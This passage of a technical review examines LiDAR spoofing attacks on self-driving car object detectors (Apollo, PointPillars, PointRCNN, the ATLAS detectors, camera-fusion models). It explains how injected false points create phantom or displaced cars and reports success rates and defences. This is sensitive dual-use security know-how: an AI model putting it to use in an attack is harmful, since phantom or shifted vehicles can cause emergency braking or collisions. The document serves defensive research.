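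Apollo, the bird's-eye-view system that Cao and colleagues attacked, uses eight fixed features for each cell of its grid. These include the maximum height, the number of points, and the cell's distance and direction from the sensor. A network then estimates whether each cell belongs to an obstacle, and the software joins the obstacle cells into objects.

| Detector | Number of points | Distance from the sensor | Free space along the rays |
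|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Lost in max pooling | In each point's coordinates | Not an input |
| PointRCNN | Only indirectly, from the points in the box | A separate value for each point | Not an input |
| Apollo 2.5 | A separate value for each cell | A separate value for each cell | Not an input |

Apollo 2.5 therefore received both numbers needed to detect that a car had implausibly few points. It was also the first of these detectors that researchers fooled with false points.

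### Optimised points against Apollo

In 2019, Cao and colleagues first ran three experiments without considering how Apollo's detector worked. They added false points to real road scans from Sunnyvale, California, and ran Apollo on the result. In the first experiment, they inserted clusters of up to about 100 points from real spoofing tests, some by Shin and colleagues and some their own. In the second, they placed their own clusters at 100 different angles around the car. In the third, they generated 100 random patterns of 160 points each and placed them 4 to 6 metres away. Apollo didn't report a false obstacle in any of the three experiments.

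They attributed the failure to the clusters' small size. The equipment covered only 8° horizontally. At 7 metres, that is about one metre, or half the width of a car. It also could not fill enough vertical angles to imitate a car. Size can't be the whole reason, because they later succeeded with 60 points or fewer. The random patterns had more points than that, but each point's distance was also random, so the points formed no surface.

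Cao and colleagues then searched for positions at which Apollo would accept the points. Apollo's network gives each cell an "objectness", the probability that it belongs to an obstacle, and a "positiveness", the confidence of the detection. The software groups cells with an objectness above 0.5 and keeps the groups whose average positiveness is above 0.1. The team therefore minimised

L = Σ (1 − positiveness × objectness) · M

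where the sum runs over all cells, and M is a weight that is greatest at the intended position and falls off around it. L is small when the network is confident that something stands there. They allowed themselves only three changes to a recorded cluster: rotating it around the sensor, moving it nearer or farther, and stretching its height. These limits were meant to keep the points within what their equipment could produce. The search needs full access to the network, because it has to calculate how L responds to each change.

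An attack counted as a success if Apollo reported an obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead. A direct search had an average success rate of 18.9% for clusters of 20, 40 and 60 points. Small steps got stuck in local minima, and large steps often led in the wrong direction. Starting the search from a grid of rotations and distances raised the average to 43.3%, with clusters of 60 points reaching about 75%. The paper reports this as a 2.65-fold improvement, but the two averages give 2.3. All 300 test scans came from a single 30-second drive, so the rates might differ considerably on other roads.

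A cluster optimised for one scan often worked in later scans too. Cao and colleagues inserted each successful cluster of 60 points into the next 15 scans, about 1.5 seconds of driving, and it still worked more than 75% of the time on average. Whether a cluster worked also depended on the detector. Sun and colleagues optimised 20 clusters that fooled a later version of Apollo, but none of them fooled PointPillars or PointRCNN.

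Cao and colleagues added only 20 points, but Apollo reported an obstacle of 283 points. The rest were reflections from the road. The grid merges everything above a patch of ground into one cell, so the software counted road points as part of the false car when they should have ruled it out. This helps to explain how so few added points could be enough to produce a false detection.

### Sparse cars moved close to the sensor

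Sun and colleagues looked for a weakness common to all detectors. They noted that a real car has as few as 60 points only when another object hides most of it or when it is far away. They suspected that detectors would accept such a sparse cluster anywhere, even if it was nearby and unobstructed.

Researchers tested three detectors: Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN. They first chose 100 partly hidden cars from KITTI that the detectors had found, and moved only the cars' points to an open spot 5 to 8 metres ahead. All three detectors still found every car. In 99.5% of cases the confidence score changed by less than 10%, so a car that had scored 0.80 would still score between 0.72 and 0.88. They repeated the test with 100 cars that were originally more than 30 metres away. The detectors again found every car, and 99.5% of the scores changed by less than 7.5%.

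One of the hidden cars had only 38 points. The points were six metres from the sensor and covered 4.92° horizontally, a strip about half a metre wide. All three detectors reported a whole car there.

These clusters break a physical rule that Sun and colleagues divide into two parts. The first, "inter-occlusion", is that if a car is only partly visible, something nearer to the sensor must hide the rest. The moved points of a partly hidden car violate this because the object that hid it is missing. The second, "intra-occlusion", is that the near side of a solid car must block every pulse that hits it, so a close car cannot have the wide gaps between points that a distant one has. The moved points of a distant car violate this because they keep those gaps.

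Real cars near the sensor are often partly hidden and produce sparse clusters, so a vehicle whose detector rejected every such cluster would be dangerous. The detector has to accept a cluster of 38 points when a van hides the rest of the car, but reject the same cluster in the open.

For the main attack, Sun and colleagues inserted their recorded and rendered traces into about 15,000 KITTI samples, 5 to 8 metres ahead of the vehicle. They needed no access to the detectors. When the traces had more than 60 points, over 80% of attempts succeeded on each of the three detectors. In describing the attack, they report that the success rate levelled off at around 85% above 80 points, but in their tests of defences they report more than 95% for the largest clusters. They also used light to produce two of the clusters in a laboratory, one with 140 points and one with 47, and inserted the measured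 points into the same scans. These attempts succeeded in 88% of cases on Apollo, 98% on PointPillars and 75% on PointRCNN.

PointRCNN was somewhat harder to fool in other comparisons too. When Sun and colleagues averaged the attack's success rate over many score thresholds, it was generally lower against PointRCNN than against PointPillars. It also fell faster against PointRCNN when they distorted the clusters by several centimetres. They suggest that individual points preserve details that a grid loses. Apollo 5.0 was the weakest detector and often accepted even clusters made without regard to shape. Cao and colleagues found otherwise with Apollo 2.5, but Sun and colleagues used clusters of up to 200 points, and Apollo 5.0 used six statistics per cell, with no information about location.

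### Why training doesn't teach the rule

Sun and colleagues attribute the weakness to image networks, which mainly combine information from neighbouring cells. A car and the van that hides part of it may be ten metres apart, so the network learns to draw a box from the visible part of the car alone.

Distance only partly explains why these detectors accept false clusters. If each of the three blocks of layers in PointPillars halves the resolution, as in the version that Hu and colleagues describe, every output depends on an area about 23 metres across. A van ten metres in front of a hidden car is inside that area, so it could affect the output for the car, although cells near the centre usually have more influence.

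A further experiment suggests that having the relevant information close together isn't enough to stop the attack. The front view is a grid with one cell for each direction from the sensor, so the van and the visible part of the car are next to each other in it. Sun and colleagues rebuilt two detectors to combine this view with the usual one, and the attack worked as well on them as on plain PointPillars. When the researchers set the front-view features to zero, accuracy on real objects fell only slightly. The detectors had learned to rely on the usual view, which was sufficient for ordinary scans.

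Adding false cars to the training data helped little. Sun and colleagues generated 100 more traces of 60 points each, put two into every KITTI training scan at places where nothing hid them, and retrained the detectors. The attack's success rate fell from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN. But accuracy on KITTI's "hard" objects, which include the most heavily hidden ones, dropped by more than 10%. The detectors apparently became less likely to accept any sparse cluster, including real ones, instead of learning to check whether something hid the rest of the object. The two defences in the same paper, CARLO and SVF, apply the occlusion rule explicitly.

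Together, these experiments are strong evidence that the three detectors ignore occlusion, but they don't rule out other weaknesses. Most of the tests use cars at close range, and the pasted clusters may differ from real ones in other ways, such as intensity.

### Which points the score depends on

If a strip half a metre wide is enough for a detector to report a car, some parts of a car may matter much more than others. In *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, You, Xu and Demetriou (2026) measured how much each part matters to PointPillars and SECOND, another voxel detector. They moved the points of a real car from a reference position to their true positions in 25 steps. At each step they calculated how strongly the detector's output responded to each point, then added up the responses. They combined the results from many KITTI and nuScenes scans into one map of a typical car, with cells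 about 10 centimetres wide.

For cars 5 to 8 metres away, most of the positive evidence was at the edges of the box, while points near the centre contributed less or counted against a car. PointPillars relied most on the left corner, and SECOND on an L shape along two edges. This is partly because a LiDAR records points only on a car's surface.

To test the maps, You and colleagues disturbed the real points in 1° slices of the scan, beginning with the slices the map ranked highest. Disturbing 30 slices made PointPillars miss every car in the test, compared with 50 when the slices were in random order. Disturbing three slices hid 97% of pedestrians, compared with about 74% for two earlier methods that disturb the middle of the object. A map made with PointPillars also worked on SECOND, which suggests that the two detectors rely on similar regions.

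All these experiments hid real objects, so they are only indirect evidence about injection. A detector that misses a car without its corners won't necessarily report one when it receives only corners. The evidence on corners is also mixed. In *Adversarial 3D Virtual Patches using Integrated Gradients* (2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, You, Hau and colleagues tried to hide cars from PointPillars by shifting points in regions of different shapes. When they shifted more than 170 points per car, an X across the car worked best, followed by the centre, the edges and the nearest corner. Hallyburton and colleagues' randomly drawn slab had no corners, yet it worked on Frustum PointNet. A direct test would inject the same number of points at the edges in one set of scans and at the centre in another, then compare how often the detector reports a car.

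## Are newer, more accurate detectors harder to fool?

In ATLAS, Zhang and colleagues tested nine detectors presented between 2021 and 2026 and found that the more accurate ones generally accepted more false vehicles, although they were better at finding a real vehicle after most of its points had disappeared. Current detectors find more real objects than those that Sun and colleagues fooled in 2020, and some also combine several scans. On the Waymo Open Dataset, PointPillars has a mean average precision (mAP) of 62.8%, while DSVT, from 2023, has 74.0%, according to *Towards Streaming LiDAR Object Detection with Point Clouds as Egocentric Sequences* (2025).

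### Nine detectors on the same phantoms

The phantoms in ATLAS have 100 to 1,000 points and either stay 15 to 20 metres ahead of the car or stand still on the road. Any predicted box that reaches an IoU of 0.7 counts as a success, however low its confidence.

CenterPoint, the oldest of the nine, looks for object centres on a map seen from above and then estimates a box around each one. CenterFormer and DSVT use transformers, networks that can relate distant parts of a scan to each other. PHiM processes the scan in sectors, in the order the sensor records them. LoGoNet adds features from camera images. CenterPoint-4f merges four scans into one point cloud. MSF and PTT refine candidate boxes from CenterPoint-4f, MSF with points from four or eight scans and PTT with boxes from 32.

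The last five columns of the table show attack success rates. The removal column comes from a separate test that deletes 90% of the points in a 60° sector around a real vehicle.

| Detector | Scans | Clean mAP (%) | Moves with car, 500–1,000 points | On road, 100–200 | On road, 300–500 | On road, 500–1,000 | Removal, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
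| LoGoNet | 1 | 68.6 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
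| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the largest clusters on the road, the attack's success rate ranged from 0.32 against CenterPoint to 0.54 against MSF-8f. LoGoNet, the only detector that also uses a camera, reported phantom objects at the same rate as the LiDAR-only DSVT (0.37). LoGoNet adds image features to the LiDAR features but doesn't require the image to confirm an object.

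Every detector accepted phantoms fixed to the road more often than phantoms that moved with the car. A detector that uses one scan can't tell how a phantom moves, so the difference must come from the phantom's position. When the car is moving, a phantom fixed to the road is more than 20 metres away for most of the block, and a cluster looks more plausible at a distance. With the ray spacing of the earlier example, the rear of a real car would return about 380 points at 17 metres but only 44 at 50 metres, so a cluster of 150 points is too sparse for a near car but more than enough for a distant one. Density can't be the whole explanation, though, because the success rate of phantoms that moved with the car stayed between 0.10 and 0.13 against CenterPoint and LoGoNet, whether the cluster had 100 points or 1,000.

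These rates are lower than the 80% or more that Sun and colleagues reported for PointPillars and PointRCNN, but that doesn't show that the newer detectors are safer. Sun and colleagues placed their clusters 5 to 8 metres ahead and didn't require an IoU of 0.7. ATLAS may also count phantoms that are hidden by real vehicles. A fair comparison would test the older detectors on the same scans, but ATLAS doesn't include those detectors.

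### Why the usual scores miss the problem

A developer who looked only at mAP would hardly notice the attack. With injected clusters of 500 to 1,000 points on the road, PTT's mAP was 74.9%, the same as on unaltered scans, although it accepted half of the phantoms. MSF-8f lost 0.3 percentage points and CenterPoint lost 0.5. DSVT lost the most, 2.2 points, but it lost nearly as much with the smallest clusters.

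One false vehicle has little effect on an average over all the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in the dataset, and half of the scans contain no phantom. Point removal has a clearer effect because removing a wide sector also hides the target's neighbours. In the 30° test, CenterPoint's average fell by 5.7 points and PTT's by 5.3.

Raising the confidence threshold would not filter out all the phantoms. For most detectors and settings, at least 20% of the phantoms scored above 0.7, according to the paper's text (a figure caption gives 25%). If a fifth of MSF-8f's phantoms scored that high in the hardest setting, about 11% of all attempts would produce a high-confidence false vehicle. Larger clusters produced higher scores, though most of PHiM's scores were below 0.4 when the phantom moved with the car.

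These results all come from simulated attacks on one dataset. The phantoms are all vehicles that stand or end up 15 to 20 metres ahead, so the results don't cover false pedestrians or a phantom that appears just in front of the bumper. *ATLAS-nuScenes*, an undated anonymous release and self-described part of ATLAS, applies the method to nuScenes, but again only for cars, and it reports no detector results. It also lowers the required IoU to 0.3, so a box 1.8 metres wide could be 0.97 metres too far to one side and still count, compared with 0.32 metres under the original rule. In its description, the number of points falls from "easy" to "hard", whereas in the paper it rises, so comparing the two requires checking the actual point counts.

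### Is accuracy to blame, or the number of scans?

Zhang and colleagues ranked the nine detectors in every injection and removal setting, then averaged each detector's ranks separately for injection and removal. The detectors that resisted removal best were the worst at resisting injection. A straight line fitted to the two sets of average ranks has an R² of 0.87, meaning that one set accounts for 87% of the variation in the other.

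This figure compares the two kinds of attack with each other, not with clean accuracy. Clean accuracy is less closely related to injection success. Across the nine detectors, a linear fit on clean mAP explains about 54% of the variation in injection success with 500 to 1,000 points on the road.

Injection success differed more clearly by the number of scans a detector uses than by its accuracy. In that setting, success was 0.32 to 0.37 against the five detectors that use one scan and 0.45 to 0.54 against the four that use several. CenterPoint-4f is 4.9 points less accurate than DSVT but accepted more phantoms. MSF-8f also accepted more than MSF-4f (0.54 against 0.46), although the four extra scans slightly lowered its clean accuracy and did not improve its resistance to removal. One reason may be that merging scans also combines their false points, so a phantom with 500 points in each of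 four scans can add 2,000 points to CenterPoint-4f's input.

MSF and PTT take their candidate boxes from CenterPoint-4f, so they also receive any phantom that CenterPoint-4f proposes. Four of the nine detectors are therefore closely related, which makes the correlation weaker evidence than it would be if all nine were independent.

The trade-off also appears among the five single-scan detectors, where those that accepted more phantoms missed fewer real vehicles in the 60° removal test. Much of this may be because both tests depend on how little evidence a detector needs to report a vehicle. A vehicle of 500 points keeps about 50 after removal, and a false cluster also provides little evidence. In the 20° test, the simulation deletes every point, so being able to recognise a vehicle from few points hardly helps, and the nine detectors missed 94% to 100% of the vehicles.

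The IoU rule also biases the results toward this pattern. An accurate detector fits its boxes tightly, so more of its false vehicles meet the 0.7 threshold. A less accurate detector could report just as many false vehicles, but with boxes too loose to count. Publishing results at an IoU of 0.3 as well would show how much of the difference comes from the threshold.

*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with studies of removal attacks in general. If the success rate includes objects that the detector would have missed anyway, a weak detector looks more vulnerable than it is. Chandorkar and colleagues exclude those objects. The definition in ATLAS doesn't mention excluding them, so its results could make accurate detectors seem better at resisting removal than they are.

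Chandorkar and colleagues also compared two older detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, with the newer PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D. They concluded that the newer detectors are as vulnerable as their predecessors, but which detectors lost the most precision depended on the attack. On nuScenes, adding points cut the average precision for cars by 85% with PointPillars, 32% with PillarNeSt, 8% with FocalFormer3D and 4% with CenterPoint. Shifting existing points cut it by 66% with CenterPoint and 10% with PointPillars. PointPillars and PillarNeSt, which lost the most precision when points were added, both divide the scan into pillars, so how a detector prepares its points may matter more than its age.

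However, that study doesn't retest ATLAS's main finding, because its attacks used full access to the network to optimise the added points to disrupt the detection of real objects. Most of the resulting errors were missed objects rather than phantoms.

### Training with pasted objects

Zhang and colleagues suspect that a common training method makes detectors accept phantoms. The method is ground-truth sampling, which Yan, Mao and Li (2018), in *SECOND*, introduced to give a detector more examples of each object. It has four steps:

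1. Before training, the program copies every annotated object in the training scans, with its box and the points inside it, into a database.
2. For each training scan, it draws several objects from the database at random.
3. It discards any that collide with other objects.
4. It appends the remaining points to the scan and adds their boxes to the correct answers.

The network then loses marks if it fails to report a pasted car.

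The method addresses a severe imbalance between positive and negative examples. SECOND considers about 70,000 candidate boxes in each KITTI scan, and a real object matches only four to six of them. A scan with three cars therefore has 12 to 18 positives among tens of thousands of negatives. Pasting in ten more cars raises the positives to between 52 and 78.

*Real-Aug* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured the benefit of pasted objects. On KITTI, they raised the average precision of SECOND from 77.8% to 81.4% for cars and from 56.5% to 65.3% for cyclists. PointPillars gained 2.5 percentage points for cars and 20.3 for cyclists. On nuScenes, CenterPoint's mAP rose only from 59.4% to 59.5%.

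Pasting is a lot like point injection. Suppose the database contains a car with 60 points because a van hid most of it. The program copies the car's points but not the van, and may paste them into an open street. The correct output is still a complete car. Sun and colleagues fooled three detectors with almost the same input, but here the network is trained to report the car. The basic method also leaves the points behind the pasted car in place, so the network learns to detect cars without shadows.

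But the resemblance is only partial. The basic method pastes an object where the sensor recorded it, with a random shift of a metre or so at most, so the number of points still suits the distance. The network therefore trains on many partly hidden cars with nothing in front of them, but few distant cars moved close to the sensor. Sun and colleagues' detectors were fooled by both kinds. ATLAS casts rays and gives its phantoms shadows, which ordinary pasted objects lack.

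Pasting is also too common to explain the ranking of the nine detectors on its own. Zhan and colleagues list PointPillars and CenterPoint among the detectors that use it, and the instructions for OpenPCDet, a widely used detection toolbox, include a step that builds a database of objects to paste for multi-scan training. Zhang and colleagues don't say which of the nine detectors were trained on pasted objects, but if all nine were, something else must make some of them more vulnerable. They suggest that stronger detectors, or those that use more context, may learn more from pasted objects.

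### Does pasting cause the weakness?

Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause by adding a memory module, Latent Occupancy Tracking (LOT), to PHiM, a detector that two of them had helped design. LOT estimates which cells around the car contain an object. It predicts the contents of one sector from the preceding sectors, averages the prediction with the current measurement, and removes cells with low confidence before PHiM detects objects.

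They trained PHiM with and without LOT on a twentieth of the Waymo data and tested both versions on a fifth of the altered scans. The table gives the injection success rates:

| Phantom | Points | PHiM | PHiM with LOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves with the car | 100–200 | 0.064 | 0.099 |
| Moves with the car | 300–500 | 0.189 | 0.209 |
| Moves with the car | 500–1,000 | 0.282 | 0.275 |
| On the road | 100–200 | 0.092 | 0.122 |
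| On the road | 300–500 | 0.244 | 0.302 |
| On the road | 500–1,000 | 0.317 | 0.323 |

LOT raised the success rate in five settings and lowered it in one. The average increase was 2.4 percentage points, though the paper reports about 3. LOT helped in all six removal tests, by an average of 2.0 points.

Zhang and colleagues had considered two explanations for the weakness. A detector's memory might reinforce an error from one scan to the next, or training with pasted objects might make false clusters look normal. LOT compares sectors within a single scan, so it can't accumulate errors from earlier scans. Zhang and colleagues therefore took the increase in injection success as support for the pasting explanation.

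This argument works only if there are no other explanations, and there is at least one. LOT also raised PHiM's clean mAP from 49.0% to 54.3%, and a detector that has become better at finding vehicles may also find more false ones, whether or not its training included pasted objects. LOT's own training could contribute too, because it learns from annotated boxes which cells contain objects and so may well give a car-shaped cluster a high score and keep it. Most importantly, the experiment changed the memory module, not the pasting. The differences are also small for two detectors trained on so little data, and the paper reports no repeated training runs to show how much the rates vary by chance.

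Before ATLAS, Zhan and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test. They trained CenterPoint on nuScenes without pasted objects, then pasted objects into the validation scans. The detector kept only 74.4% of its original mAP. It kept 93.3% when they pasted objects more realistically, with suitable positions, headings and heights and only in scenes where that kind of object occurs. A detector trained without pasted objects therefore doesn't handle them as well as real ones, which fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation.

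Yet the test didn't include a detector trained with pasted objects, so it can't show how much difference that training makes. When Zhan and colleagues allowed any kind of object in any scene but kept the other settings realistic, the score dropped to 79.5%. Much of the loss may therefore come from rare objects in unusual places, and not only from false geometry.

Zhan and colleagues also found that, on unattacked scans, pasting helped CenterPoint find more real bicycles but made it report more false ones. This is what we would expect if pasting makes a detector report objects too readily. The effect may be weaker for vehicles, because pasting raised the ratio of bicycle cells to background cells 19-fold in the nuScenes training scans, but raised the ratio for cars by only 1%.

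Some developers already limit object pasting for reasons unrelated to security. *MT-Net Submission to the Waymo 3D Detection Leaderboard* (2022) switches off pasting for the last five epochs (passes through the training data) so that training ends on realistic scans. *Group Regression for Query Based Object Detection and Tracking* (2023) does the same after 35 epochs with pasting, and warns that unnatural placement could do more harm in networks that relate distant parts of a scene. PHiM's developers mention a "faded training strategy" in the last epoch, which probably also means switching off pasting. If so, a final epoch without pasted objects wasn't enough to stop PHiM from detecting phantoms as real objects.

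The direct test would be to train one detector twice, with and without pasted objects, and run both versions on the ATLAS phantoms. No one appears to have published this test. A third version, trained on pasted objects with correct shadows and nothing missing in front of them, would show whether any difference comes from the physical errors or just from the larger number of cars. PointPillars would suit a similar test on KITTI because pasting changes its clean accuracy for cars by only 2.5 points, so a large difference in the number of phantoms would be hard to attribute to accuracy.

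## Does adding a camera stop the attack?

A camera stops most false clusters that an attacker places without regard to the image. It protects much less against a cluster in line with a real car, because the image then shows a car in the right direction and only the LiDAR data indicate its distance. Most of the evidence comes from Hallyburton and colleagues, who presented the first systematic test of camera-LiDAR fusion against LiDAR spoofing in 2022. Their large simulation used detectors from 2020 or earlier.

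### Clusters that the image contradicts

Hallyburton and colleagues first tested naive injection by repeating Sun and colleagues' attack, placing recorded traces of 10 to 200 points 5 to 8 metres ahead of the vehicle. Three LiDAR-only detectors (PointPillars, PointRCNN and PIXOR) often detected a car when the cluster had 60 points or more. The attack generally succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts against three detectors that also use a camera (Frustum PointNet, Frustum ConvNet and AVOD), and in fewer than 1% against some of them.

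The difference comes from the camera image. With the camera from the earlier example, a real car 7 metres ahead would be about 185 pixels wide and 154 pixels tall. If the image shows empty road instead, the 2D detector in Frustum PointNet draws no box there, so the 3D network never processes the false points. AVOD processes the false points but combines them with image features of an empty road.

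A naive cluster can still line up with a real car by chance. If a car is driving ahead in the same lane, false points placed straight ahead will partly fall inside its frustum. This may explain some of the few successes.

The exception was EPNet, which often accepted naive clusters. Hallyburton and colleagues attribute this to its high number of false detections. On unaltered KITTI scans, EPNet reported 2.2 times as many false objects as AVOD, and nearly 40% of all its detections were false. Such a detector apparently reports cars on little evidence. Its design may also contribute. EPNet adds image features to the LiDAR points and then searches those points for cars, so the image can lower a false car's score but doesn't determine where the detector searches. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

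In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested detectors that draw 2D boxes. They also found that fusion was usually both more accurate than a single sensor and more robust when an attack affected only one sensor. But a 2D box doesn't include distance, so these tests can't show whether a detector has placed a real car at the wrong range, which is the error the frustum attack is meant to cause.

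Even without alignment, a camera gives limited protection. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) reports that an ordinary spoofing attack failed against AVOD because the camera data corrected the error. However, points optimised to attack fusion models made them report a false object just ahead with high confidence, without any change to the camera image.

### Why a genuine image can support a false distance

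The frustum attack places the false points in line with a real car, so they are consistent with the unaltered camera image.

A car's apparent size in a single image gives a rough clue to its distance. In the example camera, a car 1.5 metres tall and 25 metres away is 43 pixels tall. If the LiDAR data put the same car at 32 metres, it would have to be 1.9 metres tall to appear the same size. Many vans are that tall, so a shift of 7 metres is hard to rule out from size alone. At 50 metres the car would have to be 3 metres tall, which a detector could in principle recognise as too tall for an ordinary car.

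A second camera would measure distance better. If two cameras were half a metre apart, the car's position in their images would differ by 14.4 pixels at 25 metres and by 11.3 pixels at 32 metres. The fusion detectors in the study use one image, so they can't make this comparison.

The attack's effect on the output depends on how the system combines the sensors. The detector may report a car at the false points (a false positive), miss the real car (a false negative), or do both at once (the translation outcome).

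### Cascaded fusion can move the real car

In Hallyburton and colleagues' example of 20 random points placed 7 metres behind a car with 238 real ones, the car stood 25 metres from the sensor. Frustum PointNet processed the scene as follows:

1. The 2D detector found the real car in the unaltered image and drew a box around it.
2. The system selected all the LiDAR points that project into this box, including the 238 real points and the 20 false ones.
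3. The 3D network separated the points that it took for the car from the background.
4. It estimated one 3D box, and placed it around the false points.

Only 8% of the 258 points were false, yet they determined the result. Frustum PointNet outputs one 3D box for each 2D box, so once it put that box in the wrong position, it couldn't also report the real car at 25 metres. For this type of detector, a false positive in a real car's frustum therefore also means a false negative.

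The 2D box keeps the network from searching a naively injected cluster on an empty road, but here it makes the network search for a car in a region that contains false points.

It is unclear why 20 points outweighed 238. Hallyburton and colleagues found that the shadow behind a car was especially vulnerable. They suggested overfitting or a general weakness in how networks treat free space as possible causes, but left the question to future work. A shadow normally contains no points, so a cluster there is isolated, which may make it easier for the network to treat as an object. In a second case, 65 false points shifted the detected position of a car with 492 real points. The car was 16 metres away, but Frustum PointNet reported it at 20, 24 or 27 metres depending on where the false points were. Both cases are examples of successful attacks, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such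 attacks work.

A shift that makes a car appear too close may cause emergency braking in the vehicle behind it, while one that makes the car appear 7 metres too far away may cause that vehicle to brake too late.

### Feature-level fusion can report two cars

AVOD starts with many candidate 3D boxes in the space around the vehicle, rather than a single 2D box. For each candidate, it combines features from the matching parts of the image and a top-down LiDAR map, then calculates a score.

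In the same example, one of these boxes surrounds the real car at 25 metres and another surrounds the false points at 32 metres. Both project onto the real car in the image. The nearer box covers about 52 pixels of the image's width and the farther one about 41, so the farther box still contains most of the car. Its image features look like a car, and its part of the LiDAR map contains points. In naive injection, the image features would have come from the road.

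AVOD can give both boxes a high score, and nothing limits it to one car per region of the image, so it may report both the real car and a false one behind it. The attack fails when the false points are very close to the real car, because the detector merges the two into one detection. Hallyburton and colleagues found this dead zone around the target for every detector in the large study.

Point-level fusion should have a similar weakness, although they did not treat it as a separate type. The 20 false points project onto the real car just as the 238 real points do, so the same pixels would give them a high "car" score. The camera would then make the false points more convincing than they would be to a LiDAR-only detector.

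### Late fusion depends on the matching rule

In late fusion, the LiDAR detector works independently, so it is as easy to fool as any detector that uses only LiDAR. The camera can help only afterwards, when the software compares the LiDAR boxes with the camera boxes.

Suppose the LiDAR detector reports the real car at 25 metres and a false car of the same size at 32 metres. By the same calculation as for the pedestrian, the false car's box overlaps the camera's box with an IoU of (25/32)², or 0.61, which is enough for a system that requires 0.5. A false car in front of the real one has the larger box, so its distance becomes the numerator. At 18 metres, the IoU is (18/25)², or 0.52. False cars between about 18 and 35 metres away would therefore pass. If the real car were 50 metres away, the range would be about 35 to 71 metres.

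Two LiDAR boxes now overlap one camera box, and the result depends on the software's matching rules. If several LiDAR boxes may match the same camera box, the system reports both cars. If only the best match counts, the camera box is matched to the real car, whose box fits the image exactly, and the false car is left unmatched. A system that discards unmatched LiDAR boxes rejects the false car. A system that keeps them reports it, and would also have reported a naive cluster despite the camera. Keeping unmatched boxes is useful because a camera can miss a real car in the dark or in glare.

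A strict rule still fails if the LiDAR detector misses the real car and reports only the false one. The camera box then matches the false car, so the real car appears to have moved (a translation). More generally, Zhang, Luo and colleagues state in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) that an error in one sensor's data affects the rest of the system only if it dominates the fusion step.

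Hallyburton and colleagues tested late fusion only in a separate study of Apollo. They placed false points in front of a car, and the software reported a nearby object. They did not include Apollo in their large simulation, so there is no comparable success rate for late fusion.

### Seventy-five million simulated attacks

The large simulation covered seven detectors: the three LiDAR-only detectors, plus Frustum PointNet, Frustum ConvNet, AVOD and EPNet. Hallyburton and colleagues used the KITTI validation scans and targeted each suitable car in turn. They excluded cars that the detector had missed before the attack, which avoids the bias that Chandorkar and colleagues describe in studies of removal.

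The experiments used clusters of 2 to 200 points, placed from 10 metres in front of each target to 30 metres behind it. For each case, they recorded whether the detector reported a car near the false points and whether it still reported the real one. There were about 11 million cases per detector, and over 75 million in total.

The attack worked with false points placed either in front of or behind the target, and was generally more effective when the target was farther away. One likely reason is that a distant car has fewer real points, so the false points make up a larger share of the total. Adding more false points helped only up to a limit. With a well-chosen distance, 60 points worked almost as well as the full range up to 200, and two points were sometimes enough.

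Nearly 100% of targets 15 to 40 metres away were "attackable" with every detector. The same was true from 40 to 60 metres, except with Frustum ConvNet. By this measure, the detectors that used a camera were about as vulnerable as those that didn't.

### What "attackable" means

The figure of nearly 100% is the share of targets for which at least one tested combination of distance and number of points worked, not the success rate of a single attempt.

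The number of attempts per car makes a large difference. If each KITTI validation scan contained four suitable cars, 11 million cases would mean about 730 attempts on every car. Suppose that each attempt had a probability p of success and that the attempts were independent. The share of attackable cars would be

A = 1 − (1 − p)^730

If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 99.9% of the cars would be attackable, and at 0.1%, 52% would be. Repetition helps less in practice because real attempts aren't independent: a cluster that fails at one distance will often fail half a metre farther back. Attackability alone therefore can't distinguish an attack that usually works from one that works once in several hundred attempts. Single attempts may still succeed often. For AVOD, Hallyburton and colleagues also plotted ordinary success rates for particular distances and numbers of points, and they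 describe high rates of false positives on both sides of the target.

For nearly all the detectors and ranges, the smallest successful cluster averaged fewer than 20 points. This probably understates what an attacker would need, because Hallyburton and colleagues averaged only over attackable targets and, for each one, used the smallest cluster that worked at any tested distance. An attacker wouldn't know that distance in advance. Frustum PointNet needed noticeably more points than the others at medium range, so the result in which 20 points displaced 238 is not typical of that detector.

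The figures of under 5% and nearly 100% also don't show how much aligning the cluster raises the success rate, because they measure different things. The lower figure is the share of successful attempts with clusters 5 to 8 metres ahead. The higher one is the share of cars for which any attempt succeeded, over many distances and mostly much farther away. To measure the effect of alignment, an experimenter would have to insert the same cluster at the same range, both in line with a real car and beside it, and compare the success rates. The mechanisms above give good reason to expect a large difference.

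Some of the simulated clusters are also physically impossible for a sensor that records one echo per direction. With the ray spacing of the earlier examples, about 69 pulses would hit the rear of a car 40 metres away, and only 31 at 60 metres. Such a sensor couldn't record 200 false points within the outline of either car. A cluster of 60 points would fit at 40 metres, but it would replace all but about nine of the real car's points.

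The simulation keeps all the real points, so it may underestimate how often the real car disappears. It could also overestimate the attack's success, because it allows more false points than the sensor could record. This overestimate is probably small for targets closer than about 43 metres, because at least 60 pulses would hit the car and success levels off at about 60 points.

### Real cars that disappear

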